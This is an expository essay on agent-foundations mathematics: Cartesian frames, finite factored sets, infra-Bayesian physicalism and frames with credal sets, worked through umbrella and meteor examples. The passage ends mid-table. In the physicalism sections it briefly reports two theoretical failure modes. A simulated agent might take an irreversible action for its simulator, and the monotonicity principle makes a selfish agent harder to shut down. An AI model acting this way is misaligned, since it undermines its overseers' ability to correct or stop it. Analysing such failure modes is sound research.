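Garrabrant also hopes to cover games in which the players choose probabilities. The obstacle is the same contradiction that keeps an agent from observing what it controls. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and each can base that choice on the other's. If Alice's policy is to match Bob and Bob's is to differ from Alice, no pair of choices fits both policies.

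Garrabrant suggests restricting how a policy can depend on what the agent observes, for example to continuous functions. If Alice shows heads with probability p and Bob with probability q, her policy becomes p = q and his becomes q = 1 − p, and both hold when p = q = 1/2. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any two continuous policies of this kind have at least one consistent pair of probabilities. But this restriction rules out playing to win, which isn't continuous, since Alice should always show tails if q is below 1/2 and always show heads if it is above. Garrabrant therefore also mentions Kakutani functions, which can return a range of probabilities when a player is indifferent.

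This would bring probabilities into frames, but in the rows of the matrix, because Alice's probabilities are part of what she chooses. Infra-Bayesianism needs them in the columns, since Kosoy and Appel put all randomness in the environment.

The remaining direction is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what the agent knows. Suppose an agent must say at once whether 8,051 is prime. It isn't, since 8,051 = 83 × 97, and there is no possible world in which it is. A frame that contains only possible worlds therefore has one column:

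| | 8,051 is not prime |
|---|---|
| **say "prime"** | wrong |
| **say "not prime"** | right |

In this frame, the agent controls whether its answer is right, but in practice it can only guess. We could represent the agent's uncertainty by adding a column in which 8,051 is prime, but the cells of that column would contradict arithmetic. The theory has no rule for which contradictions to admit or what else would be true in such a world.

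Garrabrant calls extending frames to logical uncertainty a major open problem. Putting a credal set on the columns wouldn't solve it, because assigning probabilities to the columns requires first deciding what they are.

His other questions are more technical. For example, he asks how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a morphism exists between two frames. He also suspects that someone better at category theory could rewrite the framework from scratch.

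### Probabilities and plans from other researchers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, wrote posts about what he calls generalised models, which describe the world by a set of features and can assign probabilities to combinations of those features. He also wrote about how to treat a Cartesian frame as one of these models. This is a step towards frames with probabilities, but joining them to infra-Bayesian decision theory would still require adding a credal set and the maximin rule.

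The *Open Agency Architecture* (2022), a plan for safe AI by the researcher known as davidad, cites work from both programmes: Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) and Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a proposal for reaching the architecture in small steps, the plan is to use AI systems nearly as general as humans to build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train an AI inside the simulation and prove that it respects people's coarse preferences and avoids catastrophe.

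Such a plan could use both kinds of theory. No simulation of the world will be exact, so it would help to leave some probabilities in the model unspecified. Defining catastrophe may also require specifying where a person or an organisation ends and the rest of the world begins. But a plan can use two theories for separate purposes without combining them, and nothing in the summary requires a frame with a credal set over its environments. The work by Garrabrant that davidad cites also dates from after Garrabrant had largely moved on from Cartesian frames.

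### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant's next framework was finite factored sets. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds with a list of *factors*. Each factor is a question that groups the worlds by answer, and every combination of one answer per question must match exactly one world.

For example, in the four umbrella worlds, we can ask whether the agent has an umbrella, whether it rains, and whether the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains.

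| | umbrella? | rain? | match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ur** | yes | yes | yes |
| **us** | yes | no | no |
| **nr** | no | yes | no |
| **ns** | no | no | yes |

Any two of these questions can serve as the factors, because any pair of answers picks out one world. All three can't be factors together, because some combinations of answers, such as "yes, yes, no", fit no world.

Garrabrant uses factors to define time. The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. One question comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors. Orthogonality is his counterpart to probabilistic independence, but it depends only on which combinations of answers are possible.

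If the factors are "umbrella?" and "rain?", they are orthogonal, and both come before "match?" because its history contains them. If we instead take "match?" and "rain?" as the factors, "match?" comes before "umbrella?". The order of events has changed although the worlds are the same. Garrabrant had noticed the same freedom in the choice of basic options in C₂.

Finite factored sets were largely an attempt to discover which factorisation is the true one. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant reports that over the following year he came to think instead that we may need several frames at once, with no single factorisation that refines them all. The umbrella worlds are a small example. They can be factored into "umbrella?" and "rain?" or into "match?" and "rain?", but no finer factorisation contains both.

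Garrabrant didn't return to Cartesian frames after this change of mind. When the mathematician Andrew Critch suggested renaming them "Cartesian factorizations", Garrabrant replied that the benefit seemed small and that he cared more about building up factored sets. He also thought factored sets were wrong in one respect, because they can't express the direction in which two things are entangled.

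### Boundaries between objects and between facts

*Boundaries vs Frames* responds to a series of posts by Critch about the boundaries of living things. Garrabrant distinguishes boundaries, which divide up the objects in the world, from frames, which divide up the ways the world could be, though he doesn't insist on these words.

Suppose the world consists of three switches, each either on or off, so it has eight possible states. A boundary might put switch 1 in the agent and switches 2 and 3 in the environment. The agent then has two possible states and the environment has four. The 2 × 4 pairs correspond one-to-one with the eight states of the world, so this boundary also gives a frame.

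Other frames correspond to no boundary. For example, no set of switches is the agent if the agent's state is whether switches 1 and 2 agree, and the environment's state is again the positions of switches 2 and 3. There are still eight pairs, and each fits exactly one state of the world, because we can work out the position of switch 1 from the position of switch 2 and whether the two agree.

Garrabrant wants frames of this sort for things that aren't made of particular atoms, such as genes, memes and algorithms. One algorithm may run on many computers, and if an organism's environment predicts it, the organism is in a sense present in the prediction too. He expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones, and he expects models that describe them to become more useful.

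These frames are more restricted than the Cartesian frames of 2020 because each pair of an agent state and an environment state must give a different world. C₁ meets this condition, but C₂ does not because its eight cells contain only four different worlds.

Garrabrant then loosens the requirement that agent and environment be completely independent by allowing a *thick* boundary, which belongs to both. For example, a door might separate a room from a corridor, with two possible states each for the room, the door and the corridor. Counting the door as part of both sides gives each side four states, which makes 16 pairs. Only eight of these are possible, because the door must be in the same state in both. Once the door's state is fixed, the room and corridor can vary freely, so all four combinations of their states are possible.

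Garrabrant describes the main problem of decision theory as finding out how to think of the world as a function of one's actions. A factorisation into agent and environment comes close to solving this problem because it specifies what would happen under each action. He avoids stating any of this in terms of probability.

The definitions of the two theories still let us translate a claim about what is possible into infra-Bayesian terms. The claim that the two sides agree about the door corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that give probability zero to the eight pairs in which they disagree. But this translation captures only the facts about the door, not which side is choosing.

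### Physicalism without a starting line

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel drop the boundary between agent and environment. They argue that this boundary isn't a well-defined property of the physical universe, and that an agent that starts from it will also learn badly.

Physics describes particles or fields, but a cybernetic agent's hypotheses have to predict the pixels its camera will record. The agent therefore needs *bridge rules* in addition to the laws of physics. These rules specify where the agent is in the universe, how the state of the universe translates into its observations, and how its actions affect that state. They make every realistic hypothesis longer, so an agent that favours short hypotheses will consider realistic ones less likely.

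Kosoy and Appel argue that this added complexity can slow practical learners much more than it slows Solomonoff induction, which needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to learn a kilobyte of bridge rules. Their point can be seen in an agent that gets a reward only when it enters the right password, and for which a wrong attempt rules out only that password. The agent needs about 5,000 attempts on average for four digits and about 50 million for eight, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 10,000.

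They add several further complaints:

- **Events that seem simple to the agent.** "All my pixels turn black" is short to state in terms of observations. A cybernetic agent must therefore take seriously the hypothesis that the world behaves quite differently afterwards. In physical terms, someone has thrown a towel over a camera, and that shouldn't affect the laws of nature.
- **Origins.** Evolution explains why there are humans, which counts in its favour for us. An agent that takes its own existence as given has nothing to explain, so it can't credit a theory for explaining it.
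- **Simulations.** A superintelligent agent in some hypothetical universe could simulate the cybernetic agent in a way that makes the bridge rules very simple. The agent may then become almost certain that it is in the simulation, and take an irreversible action that benefits the simulator.

Their alternative starts from programs. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program, so for the agent it amounts to a state of mathematics. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint infra-Bayesian belief about which computational universe is the true one and what state the physical universe is in. The agent can therefore leave open whether a primality-testing program will return "prime" for 8,051. This gives it the extra column that a Cartesian frame lacked, although the theory works with a fixed list of programs and someone still has to supply a belief about how those programs are related.

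The agent then locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code on. It might find no copies of itself, one copy, or many.

### Which programs does the universe run?

To answer this question, Kosoy and Appel define the *bridge transform*. It takes a physicalist hypothesis and returns an infra-Bayesian belief about which facts about programs the physical state settles. If the physical state settles what a program outputs, the universe has in effect run the program. The transform is based on the principle that if the physical state doesn't settle an output, we could change the output without changing anything physical.

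A case with one program and one lamp shows how this works. The program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. With numbers chosen for illustration, the probabilities for the lamp are:

| | lamp off | lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| **if the output is 0** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **if the output is 1** | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **smaller of the two** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The probability that the universe didn't run the program is at most 0.4. If the program didn't run, we could change the output without affecting the lamp. So the probability that the lamp is off and the program didn't run can't exceed what the hypothesis allows for either output. Those limits are 0.9 and 0.3, so this probability is at most 0.3. By the same argument, the probability that the lamp is on and the program didn't run is at most 0.1, and the two bounds add up to 0.4.

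If the lamp always showed the output, the two rows would not overlap and the program would certainly have run. If the lamp ignored the output, the rows would be identical and the program might not have run. With more programs, the transform applies the same test to every way of reassigning their outputs.

The transform gives only an upper limit on the probability that a program didn't run, so it never rules out that the universe ran the program, even when nothing in the hypothesis suggests it. Kosoy and Appel want this because a closer look at the world might reveal a small computer that the coarser description left out. More detail should narrow the agent's uncertainty without overturning what it had already concluded.

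To compare policies, the agent considers only the computational universes in which its own program does what the policy says. It applies this condition only to histories that have really occurred. Otherwise it would be responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. The definition is presented as tentative, with no proof yet that physicalist agents learn faster than cybernetic ones.

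### The monotonicity problem

The transform never rules out that a program ran, and this restricts what a physicalist agent can want. The agent evaluates a policy by its largest expected loss over everything its hypothesis allows.

Suppose the program in the lamp example simulates a happy life, and the agent's loss is 0 if the universe runs the program and 5 if not. The largest expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2. The agent can reduce this maximum by making the lamp depend more on the program's output.

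Now suppose the program simulates a miserable life, so that the loss is 5 if the universe runs the program and 0 if not. Since the hypothesis always allows that the universe ran it, the largest expected loss is 5 whatever the lamp does. The agent therefore has no reason to try to prevent the simulation, because doing so wouldn't reduce that loss.

Preferences have their intended effect only if they never rank running more programs as worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, it implies that death is the worst possible outcome and that extra copies are never bad. They define the agent's loss as the lowest loss among its copies, so an agent with copies whose losses are 2 and 7 has a loss of 2. They point out that this makes a selfish agent harder to shut down.

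Human preferences don't seem to work like this, since people can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing. The two authors consider several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, because they evolved to treat their own minds as special. An agent may never be quite sure that death is the end, in which case it needn't rank death as the worst outcome. One could also accept the principle and its odd consequences.

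An easy technical fix would be to assume that a program ran only where the hypothesis implies that it did. In the lamp example, the probability that it didn't run would then be exactly 0.4, and the agent could lower or raise it. But the agent's conclusions would no longer be guaranteed to hold under a more detailed description of the world, and Kosoy and Appel expect this to damage its ability to learn.

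They also argue that the principle might do little harm in an AI that serves human preferences. The AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but if those are the only options left, something has already gone badly wrong. They add that they may have overlooked other failures.

Reviewing the theory a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She had made little progress on the theory's open problems because she had mostly worked on regret bounds for infra-bandits. The theory was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later introduced definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it describes as the biggest limitation of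 the original version.

### Putting the line back

If physicalism is more general than the cybernetic model, it should be able to represent an agent that is separate from its environment. Kosoy and Appel check this by translating belief functions into physicalist hypotheses. In the translation, the physical states are complete histories of actions and observations. The possible computational universes are the agent's policies, because the agent is the only program involved.

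The translation uses a different picture of an environment. Suppose an agent sees the weather and then decides whether to carry an umbrella, and it rains with probability 0.3. We can write the environment as one table of numbers for all four histories:

| | umbrella | no umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **rain** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **sun** | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The numbers add up to 2, so the table isn't a probability distribution. But a policy picks one entry from each row, and those entries always add up to 1. For example, carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains picks 0.3 from the first column and 0.7 from the second. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis uses a set of such tables instead of one.

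Kosoy and Appel prove that, under two conditions, the translated hypothesis gives each policy the same loss as the original. What happens must depend only on actions the agent actually takes, and nothing may run the agent's program on histories that don't occur. If something simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, a selfish physicalist agent may count the simulated experience as its own, and the two losses can differ.

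The two kinds of agent also disagree about how plausible the translation is. The translation has to include the agent's source code, which is long if the agent is highly intelligent. So a highly intelligent physicalist agent would start with a low probability that it is separate from the world, while a similarly intelligent cybernetic agent would start with a low probability that it isn't.

This translation comes closer to Cartesian frames than anything else in Kosoy and Appel's theory. The umbrella table describes C₂ with a probability on each column, since each policy in C₂ also selects one world for rain and one for sun. But the translation starts from a single, already chosen boundary between agent and environment. Garrabrant uses morphisms to compare different boundaries over the same worlds, and the physicalist theory has no rule for relating the tables for two such boundaries.

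## What changes when a frame's environment carries a set of probabilities?

The definitions of the two theories are enough to build a frame whose environment carries a credal set. The models, numbers and proofs below follow from those definitions and have no published source, except for points credited to a person or work.

### Probabilities on the columns

We start with a finite frame (A, E, ·) over a set of worlds W and add two things. One is a utility function u, which gives each world a number. The other is a credal set K of probability distributions over E. The value of an option a is its lower expectation,

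V(a) = min Σ P(e) · u(a · e), summed over all e in E, with the minimum taken over all P in K,

and the agent chooses the option with the highest value. K must contain at least one distribution, so E can't be empty. Since the probabilities belong to the columns of the matrix, we can call this a frame with *credal columns*.

The credal set is the new part of the frame. The utilities need no new definitions, because applying u to every cell is one way of making the worlds coarser, as when numbers replaced the snacks.

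The same K applies to every option, so the agent's choice has no effect on how likely each column is. The choice still affects what happens, because each column specifies the outcome of each option.

### The umbrella with numbers

Consider C₁, in which the agent can't see the weather, and suppose its utilities are:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **carry the umbrella** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **leave it** | 0 | 1 |

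The agent knows only that the probability of rain, p, is between 0.2 and 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has expected utility 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, which is lowest when rain is least likely, so its value is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 1 − p, which is lowest when rain is most likely. Its value is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the agent carries the umbrella.

The two options have different worst cases, so no single probability of rain produces both values. A Bayesian who thinks the probability is 0.3 expects 0.66 from carrying the umbrella and 0.7 from leaving it, so leaves it. A Bayesian would carry it only if the probability were above 1/3.

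Which agent does better depends on the true probability. If it is 0.2, the Bayesian's choice is worth 0.8, which is 0.16 more than the cautious agent's 0.64. If it is 0.6, the cautious agent's choice is worth 0.72, which is 0.32 more than the Bayesian's 0.4.

In C₂, the agent sees the weather first and has two more options:

| | rain | sun | lower expectation | expected utility if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
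| **carry** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| **leave** | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **carry only if it rains** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| **carry only if it is sunny** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Both agents now carry the umbrella only if it rains. This option has the highest utility in each column, so it is the best choice under any credal set. Probabilities affect the decision only when no option is best in every column, which is why the agent needs them in C₁.

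The frame does not determine the limits of 0.2 and 0.6, and the decision can be sensitive to them. Suppose an agent starts from the Bayesian's 0.3 but allows for an error of d in either direction. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 0.66 − 0.2d and leaving it is worth 0.7 − d. These are equal when d = 0.05, so an agent that is sure of 0.3 leaves the umbrella at home, while one that allows anything from 0.24 to 0.36 takes it.

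Rohin Shah raised a related worry about infra-Bayesianism, that a credal set should reflect what the agent knows about the world but also determines how cautious the agent is, and these two roles could conflict. In his example, the odd bits of a sequence come from another agent who seems a little more likely to choose 1 than 0. An agent with ordinary risk aversion would make a small bet on 1, but an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits wouldn't bet at all. Shah left open whether the two roles might be the same. In the umbrella example, a wide range could mean either that the forecast is poor or that the agent wants to play it safe, and K doesn't show which.

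### From expected utility to pure possibility

If K contains a single distribution, the lower expectation is the ordinary expected utility. This special case is the extension that Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for.

At the other extreme, K contains every distribution over E. For each column, one of these distributions gives that column probability 1. The value of an option is then the lowest utility in its row, since an average can't be lower than the lowest number being averaged. With no information about the weather, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.6 and leaving it is worth 0.

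This extreme gives us back Garrabrant's definition of what an agent can ensure. Let S be a property, and set the utility of a world to 1 if it is in S and 0 if it isn't. The value of an option is now the *lower probability* of S, the smallest probability that S holds if the agent takes that option. When K contains every distribution, S is ensurable exactly when some option gives it a lower probability of 1:

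- If option a ensures S, every cell in its row has utility 1. The average is therefore 1 under every distribution.
- If option a doesn't ensure S, there is a column e in which a leads to a world outside S. K contains the distribution that gives e probability 1, and under it S has probability 0.

Similarly, S is preventable exactly when some option makes its largest possible probability 0.

Topos Institute's *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023) also treats imprecise probability as a generalisation of both probability and nondeterminism. It suggests using convex sets of distributions, which form a monad, a structure from category theory for chaining uncertain steps together. It gives the weather, which is partly regular and partly noisy, as an example of a system we can describe with probabilities, and a chess opponent as an example of a nondeterministic system,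 for which a full probability model makes no sense. A single frame with credal columns can contain both. If each column specifies the weather and the opponent's strategy, K can fix the probability of rain and leave the strategy completely open.

Lower probabilities give us degrees of control between the two extremes. In C₁, the agent can neither ensure nor prevent that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. If the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6, this property has a lower probability of 0.4 when the agent leaves the umbrella behind and 0.2 when it carries the umbrella. In C₂, the agent can raise the lower probability to 1.

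A property can have a lower probability of 1 without being ensurable, because K may rule out some columns. In C₃, the frame with the meteor, the agent can't ensure that it has an umbrella. But if every distribution in K gives the meteor probability 0, carrying the umbrella gives this property a lower probability of 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues' *Assume* operation rules out environments by keeping only a chosen set F of columns. We get the same values by keeping all the columns and letting K contain every distribution that gives F probability 1. So this kind of assumption about the environment can be written as a credal set. Other credal sets can express weaker assumptions, such as that a meteor has probability at most 0.01.

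### Probabilities in the cells

We could instead leave the columns without probabilities and put a credal set over worlds in each cell, which we then call a *credal cell*. The matrix is still a Cartesian frame, but over the set of all credal sets instead of over W.

In infra-Bayesianism, a *crisp infrakernel* is a suitably continuous function that assigns a credal set to each input. For example, suppose we know that William has two cats and that Carl doesn't, but we know nothing about Amalie's cats. William's set contains only the distribution in which he has two cats with probability 1. Carl's contains every distribution in which he has two cats with probability 0, and Amalie's contains every distribution.

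A matrix with credal cells and one column gives one credal set for each option. When the options are policies and the worlds are histories, this mapping from policies to credal sets is a belief function. If the matrix has several columns, each is a belief function and serves as a separate hypothesis. An agent with a prior over the columns can average the lower expectations in each row, which is how an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates a policy. Kosoy has mentioned that an agent could also use a credal set of priors.

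Any frame with credal columns can be converted into a frame with a single column of credal cells. For a given option, each distribution over the original columns produces a distribution over worlds, and the option's cell contains all of these distributions over worlds. For example, the cell for carrying the umbrella contains every distribution in which "umbrella and rain" has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and "umbrella and sun" has the rest. The conversion doesn't change the lower expectation of any option.

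We can also convert in the other direction. Given one column of credal cells, we create a new column for every way of assigning a world to each row, and let K contain all distributions over these columns that agree with every cell. An agent that chooses a single row therefore makes the same decision in either design.

But converting to credal cells loses information. In a frame with credal columns, the same rain would spoil a day without an umbrella and make an umbrella useful. Credal cells give a separate prediction for each option, without specifying what would have happened under the other one. Kosoy and Appel discard the same information when they treat different sets of environments as equivalent because the sets give the same predictions for every policy.

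Under Garrabrant's definitions, we check whether an agent can observe rain by comparing its options column by column. This requires separate columns, but the conversion leaves only one. Each "world" is also now a credal set that may include both rainy and sunny outcomes, so we can't even state "it rains" as a property in the usual way. An infra-Bayesian agent can still respond to the weather, but only because its histories already contain observations and its policies already depend on them. Garrabrant wanted to derive observations from the matrix, so credal columns suit his purpose better than the conversion does.

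### Randomised options

The two designs can also differ when the agent randomises. Suppose the agent in C₁ rolls a die and carries the umbrella unless it rolls a six. Neither row of the matrix describes this strategy. Garrabrant has suggested that one might extend frames to cover such strategies by making the agent the infinite set of all of them.

If the agent carries the umbrella with probability q, and the die is independent of the weather, its expected utility is

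q(0.6 + 0.2p) + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 − 0.4q + (1.2q − 1)p.

When q = 5/6, the last term is zero, so the expected utility is 2/3 whatever the probability of rain. A smaller q does worse if p = 0.6, and a larger q does worse if p = 0.2. The die therefore gives the best guarantee, 2/3, slightly more than the 0.64 for always carrying the umbrella.

The advantage depends on what the agent knows about the die:

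| What the agent knows | value of rolling the die |
|---|---|
| **the die is independent of the weather** | 0.667 |
| **the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6 after any roll** | 0.6 |
| **the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6 overall** | 0.507 |

The value is 0.6 if the chance of rain is 0.2 when the die roll selects carrying the umbrella and 0.6 when it selects leaving it. Each roll then leads to the worst case for the option it selects, so the value is 5/6 × 0.64 + 1/6 × 0.4 = 0.6. We get the same value if we convert the frame to credal cells and average the two lower expectations, because the cells allow the chance of rain to differ between the two options.

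The lowest value, 0.507, occurs when the overall chance of rain is 0.2 and the die shows a six only on rainy days. The agent then leaves its umbrella at home on most rainy days. If the die could be connected to the weather like this, no choice of q would be better than always carrying the umbrella.

Kosoy and Appel make this explicit by treating every die as part of the environment. Each column must then specify both the weather and the roll, and K must specify how the two might be related. The agent gets 2/3 only if it has reason to rule out the harmful relationships.

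### Carrying probabilities back along a morphism

Suppose there is a morphism (g, h) from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), both agents have the same utility function, and D has a credal set K over its environments. The function h maps each environment of D to an environment of C, so we can also use it to map probabilities from D to C. For each distribution P in K, let h(P) be the distribution over E that gives each e the total probability P gives to all f with h(f) = e. These distributions h(P) form a credal set over E.

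With this credal set, each option a in C has the same value as the corresponding option g(a) in D:

1. Under h(P), the expected utility of a is Σ P(f) · u(a · h(f)), summed over all f in F.
2. Because (g, h) is a morphism, a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f. The sum is therefore also the expected utility of g(a) under P.
3. This is true for every P in K, so the smallest expected utility of a equals the smallest expected utility of g(a).

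The agent of D has an option with the same value for every option in C, and may have others, so it does at least as well as C's agent. For example, C₁ has a morphism to C₂ that leaves the weather unchanged. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.64 and leaving it is worth 0.4 in both frames, but the agent of C₂ can get 0.88.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post in Garrabrant's sequence, defines control in terms of morphisms, which gives a version of this result without probabilities. The definition uses a frame with a single row that contains each world in S once. A morphism from this frame to C selects one of C's options and matches each of C's environments with the world in S that the option leads to in that environment. Such a morphism exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S. Composing it with a morphism from C to D gives another proof that D's agent can ensure whatever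 C's agent can.

The result about values gives the same conclusion if K contains every distribution and the utility is 1 inside S and 0 outside. It also covers properties that the agent can make likely but cannot ensure.

The comparison can fail if the two agents have unrelated beliefs. Suppose both have the frame C₁, but C's agent is sure that the probability of rain is 0.2 and D's agent is sure that it is 1/3. The identity morphism connects the two frames, yet C's agent expects 0.8 and D's agent expects 2/3.

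We can rule this out by also requiring, in the definition of a morphism, that C's credal set contain every distribution carried back from D. C's agent must then guard against all of these distributions, and possibly others, so a is worth no more than g(a). Composing two morphisms preserves this condition, so frames with credal columns and these morphisms form a category.

Subagents are more difficult, because showing that one agent is a subagent of another may take several morphisms. Alice and Bob's team has only one environment, in which nothing else presses the button, so its credal set contains a single distribution. Carrying this distribution back along one morphism makes Alice certain that Bob presses the button, while carrying it back along the other makes her certain that he doesn't. The team's frame contains no probability for what Bob will do, because the team chooses it.

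The smallest credal set that contains both distributions allows any probability from 0 to 1 that Bob presses the button. Suppose that, for both Alice and the team, the outcome has utility 1 if the button stays unpressed and 0 if it is pressed. The team can guarantee a utility of 1, but Alice can guarantee only 0. To guarantee more, she would need information about Bob that the team's frame doesn't contain.

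### What becomes of duality

If we transpose a frame with credal columns to get its dual, the probabilities move from the columns to the rows, which are now the agent's options, so the dual isn't a frame with credal columns.

Giving both sides probabilities would restore the symmetry. Armstrong's generalised models can represent a frame with a single joint distribution over options, environments and worlds, which we can transpose. But this requires a probability for each of the agent's options, which caused trouble for the agent choosing between $5 and $10. Armstrong's version avoids dividing by zero by requiring every pair of an option and an environment to have a positive probability. An agent that used this distribution for its own beliefs could therefore never be certain what it would do.

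Alternatively, we could make each distribution in K a column. Each cell would then contain a lottery over worlds, and the agent would evaluate an option by the worst lottery in its row. This is an ordinary frame over lotteries, so it has a dual. However, "rain" and "sun" would no longer be columns, so the matrix would no longer show how an option depends on the weather.

The dual of a decision problem would also need a utility function for the environment, an idea that *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls "a bit weird". The maximin rule suggests one, since the agent chooses as if the environment were minimising the agent's utility. The dual problem is then to find the probability of rain, p, that would be worst for an agent that knew p and chose its best option. In C₁, that agent's expected utility would be the larger of 0.6 + 0.2p and 1 − p, which reaches its minimum of 2/3 when p =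 1/3.

This is also the best value that the agent could guarantee with an independent die. By a form of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two values agree in any finite frame where K is closed and convex and the agent can randomise independently of the environment. Without the die, the agent can guarantee only 0.64, so the two values differ.

### The meteor returns

In C₃, the possibility of a meteor left the agent unable to control anything. Suppose the meteor has utility 0, and the probability of rain is still between 0.2 and 0.6 if there is no meteor. If the probability of a meteor could be anything from 0 to 1, K contains a distribution in which the meteor is certain. Every option then has a value of 0, so the agent has no reason under the maximin rule to prefer one to another.

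Limiting the probability of a meteor to at most t, for any t below 1, restores the ranking. The worst case for each option then combines a meteor of probability t with the worst weather for that option, which multiplies each value in C₂ by 1 − t. Even if t is 0.9, carrying the umbrella only when it rains is worth 0.088, always carrying it 0.064 and never carrying it 0.04. The limit doesn't restore control, because its definition requires a property to hold or fail in every column, however unlikely.

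A prior over hypotheses can have the same effect as a limit. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to a hypothesis without a meteor and 1/2 to one in which the meteor's probability is completely unknown. Every option is worth 0 under the second hypothesis, so the agent's values are half of those in C₂:

| | meteor completely unknown | half the prior on no meteor |
|---|---|---|
| **carry** | 0 | 0.32 |
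| **leave** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **carry only if it rains** | 0 | 0.44 |
| **carry only if it is sunny** | 0 | 0.12 |

If we average every distribution allowed by one hypothesis with every distribution allowed by the other, we get exactly the credal set in which a meteor has probability at most 1/2. For a single decision, a prior over these two hypotheses is therefore equivalent to one credal set.

Even with Knightian uncertainty, an agent could still have a basis for a number such as 1/2. On an infra-Bayesian account, the agent could start with a prior over hypotheses that are too complex to compute with, giving more weight to simpler ones. It could then replace each hypothesis with a partial description that it can use, and keep the original weight. The probability 1/2 would then be the total weight of the hypotheses that the agent has simplified to "no meteor".

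Readers discussed this problem in the comments on Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction to infra-Bayesianism. One of them imagined an agent playing slot machines while a meteor might smash through the ceiling. He proposed that the agent ignore the meteor, partly so that it wouldn't have to evaluate every possibility. He also noticed that ignoring a possibility is optimistic if it can only make things worse, and pessimistic if it can only make them better.

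His claim holds in the umbrella model. If the meteor brought bliss, with utility 1, the worst case would be that it never came, so every option would keep its value from C₂ even if the meteor's probability were completely unknown. The maximin rule ignores possible good luck of this kind, but it ignores a harmful meteor only if something limits the meteor's probability.

The reply to his proposal was that a prior already does something similar, as with the person choosing between work and saying goodbye to their family. The reader objected that a meteor doesn't make all actions equal, since a goodbye would still be worth something. The answer was that his objection held for an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, but that with an ordinary prior over hypotheses, the meteor would change only behaviour that was easy to change, such as whether to call one's parents.

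We can calculate how cheap the call would have to be. Suppose the agent can't see the weather and carries its umbrella, and that calling its parents first lowers its utility by c if there is no meteor but raises it from 0 to 0.1 if there is one. Let w be the prior probability of the hypothesis in which the meteor's probability is unknown. As long as c is small, the call is worth making if

(1 − w)c < 0.1w.

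If w is 1/2, the agent should call as long as calling costs less than 0.1. If w is 0.05, it should call only if the cost is below about 0.005.

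## How does such an agent learn over time without dropping its plans?

The umbrella agent makes one decision, but an agent may instead make some choices, observe something and then make more. A frame's matrix doesn't show this order. Garrabrant represents time by changing the frame once the agent's earlier choices are no longer under its control. If a credal set also describes uncertainty about the environment, the agent must revise its beliefs as it learns, and the obvious way of revising them can make it abandon a good plan.

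### Four ways to redraw a frame

Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations on a frame (A, E, ·). Two of them delete rows or columns:

- **Committing** keeps only some of the agent's options. The driver who rules out the country road makes a commitment.
- **Assuming** keeps only some of the environments. Assuming that there is no meteor turns C₃ into C₂.

The other two move a choice across the line between agent and environment:

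- **Externalising** gives part of the agent's choice to the environment.
- **Internalising** gives part of the environment's choice to the agent.

To externalise a choice, we sort the agent's options into groups, with each option in exactly one group. The environment then picks a group, and the agent picks an option within it. The agent doesn't know which group the environment will pick, so it needs a plan q that contains one option q(b) from each group b. Each new environment is a pair (b, e), where e is one of the original environments, and the plan q then leads to the world q(b) · e.

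If the agent is a team of two players and its options are grouped by one player's choice, externalising that choice moves it into the environment. The other player is then the agent, and is a multiplicative subagent of the team.

Internalising works the same way with the environments. If we internalise the weather in C₁, where the agent can't see whether it is raining, the agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella. The result is equivalent to C₅, the frame of the all-powerful agent.

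We can also form the groups from facts about the world. For example, to externalise a digit of a number, we group together the options that agree on that digit in every environment.

### A number chosen in turns

In Garrabrant's example of time, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second, and Yosef chooses the third. The possible worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111.

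Each of Yosef's options consists of a first digit and a rule for the third, which can be 0, 1, a copy of the second digit or its opposite. Zoe can choose 0, choose 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it. Yosef's frame is:

| | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
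| **0, then opposite** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
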